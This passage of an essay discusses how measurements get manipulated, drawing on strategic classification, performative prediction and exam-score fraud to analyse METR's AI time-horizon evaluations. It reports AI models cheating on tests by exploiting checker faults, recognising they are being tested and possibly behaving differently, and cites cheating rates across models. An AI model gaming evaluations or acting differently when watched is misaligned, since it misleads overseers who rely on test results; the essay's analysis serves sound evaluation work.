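METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

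The trend served as a fallback forecast. It gives a sensible estimate for a typical new model but can't reveal a model that breaks it. The other benchmark results came from the company under evaluation. The conclusion is plausible, but the horizon itself added little support for it this time.

### Predictions that change behaviour

In strategic classification, a computer science problem that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, an evaluator announces a rule, and people then change their measured characteristics if they gain more than they lose by doing so. The evaluator tries to choose a rule that will still be accurate after those changes.

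In the exam example, the evaluator could raise the pass mark to 70. Students with true scores between 65 and 70 would then alter their scores to reach it, while those below 65 would not find it worthwhile. Exactly the students who deserve to pass under the old standard would pass, but those between 65 and 70 would have to alter their scores to do so.

This solution also requires everyone to face the same deterrents to manipulation. If some students find it worthwhile to add ten points and others refuse to add any, a student with a true score of 60 passes at the new mark while an honest student with 69 fails. The large differences between New York schools suggest that deterrents or motives vary widely in practice.

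The model treats all changes in scores alike, but a student who gains five points by studying has learned something, so the reported score is still accurate. Evaluators therefore want real improvement to be easy and false improvement to be hard.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, which covers any prediction that changes the data it is about. For example, investors who trade on a published predictor of stock returns can make it less accurate. Let L(θ, φ) be the average error of prediction rule φ on the data that appear while rule θ is in force. A rule θ is stable if no other rule φ has a lower error on those data. It is optimal if it minimizes L(θ, θ), which takes into account how people would react to each alternative rule.

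Suppose there is one student at each whole-number true score from 0 to 100, and those with true scores of at least 65 deserve to pass. Students raise their scores by up to five points if that lets them reach the pass mark. After each exam, the evaluator learns the true scores and raises the pass mark by one point if doing so would have reduced the number of wrong results.

| Pass mark | True scores raised to it | Wrong results | Wrong results if the mark had been one point higher |
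|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 60 to 64 | 5 | 1 |
| 66 | 61 to 65 | 4 | 2 |
| 67 | 62 to 66 | 3 | 3 |
| 70 | 65 to 69 | 0 | 6 |

The evaluator raises the pass mark from 65 to 66 and then to 67, but stops there because a mark of 68 would have produced just as many errors on the same reports. The rule is now stable, although three students pass who shouldn't. A mark of 70 would produce no errors, but the evaluator doesn't find it because each comparison assumes that students would have reported the same scores under a different mark.

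### What reduces manipulation

The clearest success in these cases came in New York, where teachers from other schools took over the marking, so nobody who knew the student could add the missing points. Dee and colleagues also cite a Romanian study in which cameras at a school-leaving exam significantly reduced fraud. Fewer poor students went to college as a result, so preventing manipulation can harm people who had benefited from it.

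Keeping tests secret protects against a different kind of manipulation, in which developers train a model on the answers. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%, up or down, so there is little sign that publishing them has generally inflated the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks. Most of the difference came from five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the model is unusually good at this type of task, so the drop is stronger evidence that a few tasks can greatly affect the estimate than it is of manipulation.

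Secrecy also didn't prevent GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating, because a model can look for faults in a test it has never seen. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave differently even if nobody had disclosed the tasks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

New tasks can restore the range that an old test has lost. METR's next update, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which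 METR's staff found useful.

A model can pass a task falsely by exploiting faults in an automatic checker. Having people judge the results instead prevents this, but makes testing slower and more subjective. New tasks do little to counter training on the general type of problem unless they are a different type of problem from the old ones.

New tasks can also make results harder to compare over time. METR enlarged its suite in January and found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days (METR, 2026). That is reassuring about the trend, but the calculation reused the old estimates for the three earliest models, so the two trends were not fully independent.

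Using several measures makes manipulation harder if each has to be altered separately. A student who must pass two exams and is equally far below the pass mark on both needs twice as much effort as with one exam, so altering the scores is worthwhile only within 2.5 points of the mark instead of 5. This advantage disappears if one action raises both scores, as when training on coding problems improves a model's results on several coding tests.

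A measure that doesn't come from a test can provide a better check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with OpenAI's internal research tasks, on which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart implied. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, which makes them easier than much real work. The comparison shows that a high horizon on those tasks is weak evidence about messier ones, not that anyone manipulated the chart.

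Evaluators can also replace a pass mark with a graded score. If the benefit B rose evenly over all 100 exam points, each point would be worth B/100. In the original example, where B equals the cost of altering five points, an extra point would be worth only a twentieth of its cost, so nobody would gain by adding one. If altering a point cost less than B/100, everyone would want to add points, and a density test would find no break.

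METR's expenditure horizon is a graded measure of the budget at which an AI and a person can achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Closer checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, so graded results also need verification, even when nobody is cheating.

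Retesting after people or models have adapted shows whether a measure still works. This was possible with New York's scores because the pile-ups could be measured before and after each reform. For AI models, evaluators can repeat a test with clearer instructions or try to provoke the problem, as Howe did with an artificial language designed to make his own alarm give a wrong result.

In recent tests by the start-up Gray Swan, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The choice of counting rule would barely affect GPT-6.2 Astra's score on such a test but could determine Gemini 3.8 Flash's. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may reflect a real improvement, but the model is also more aware of being tested, so it is less certain that it cheats as rarely in ordinary use.
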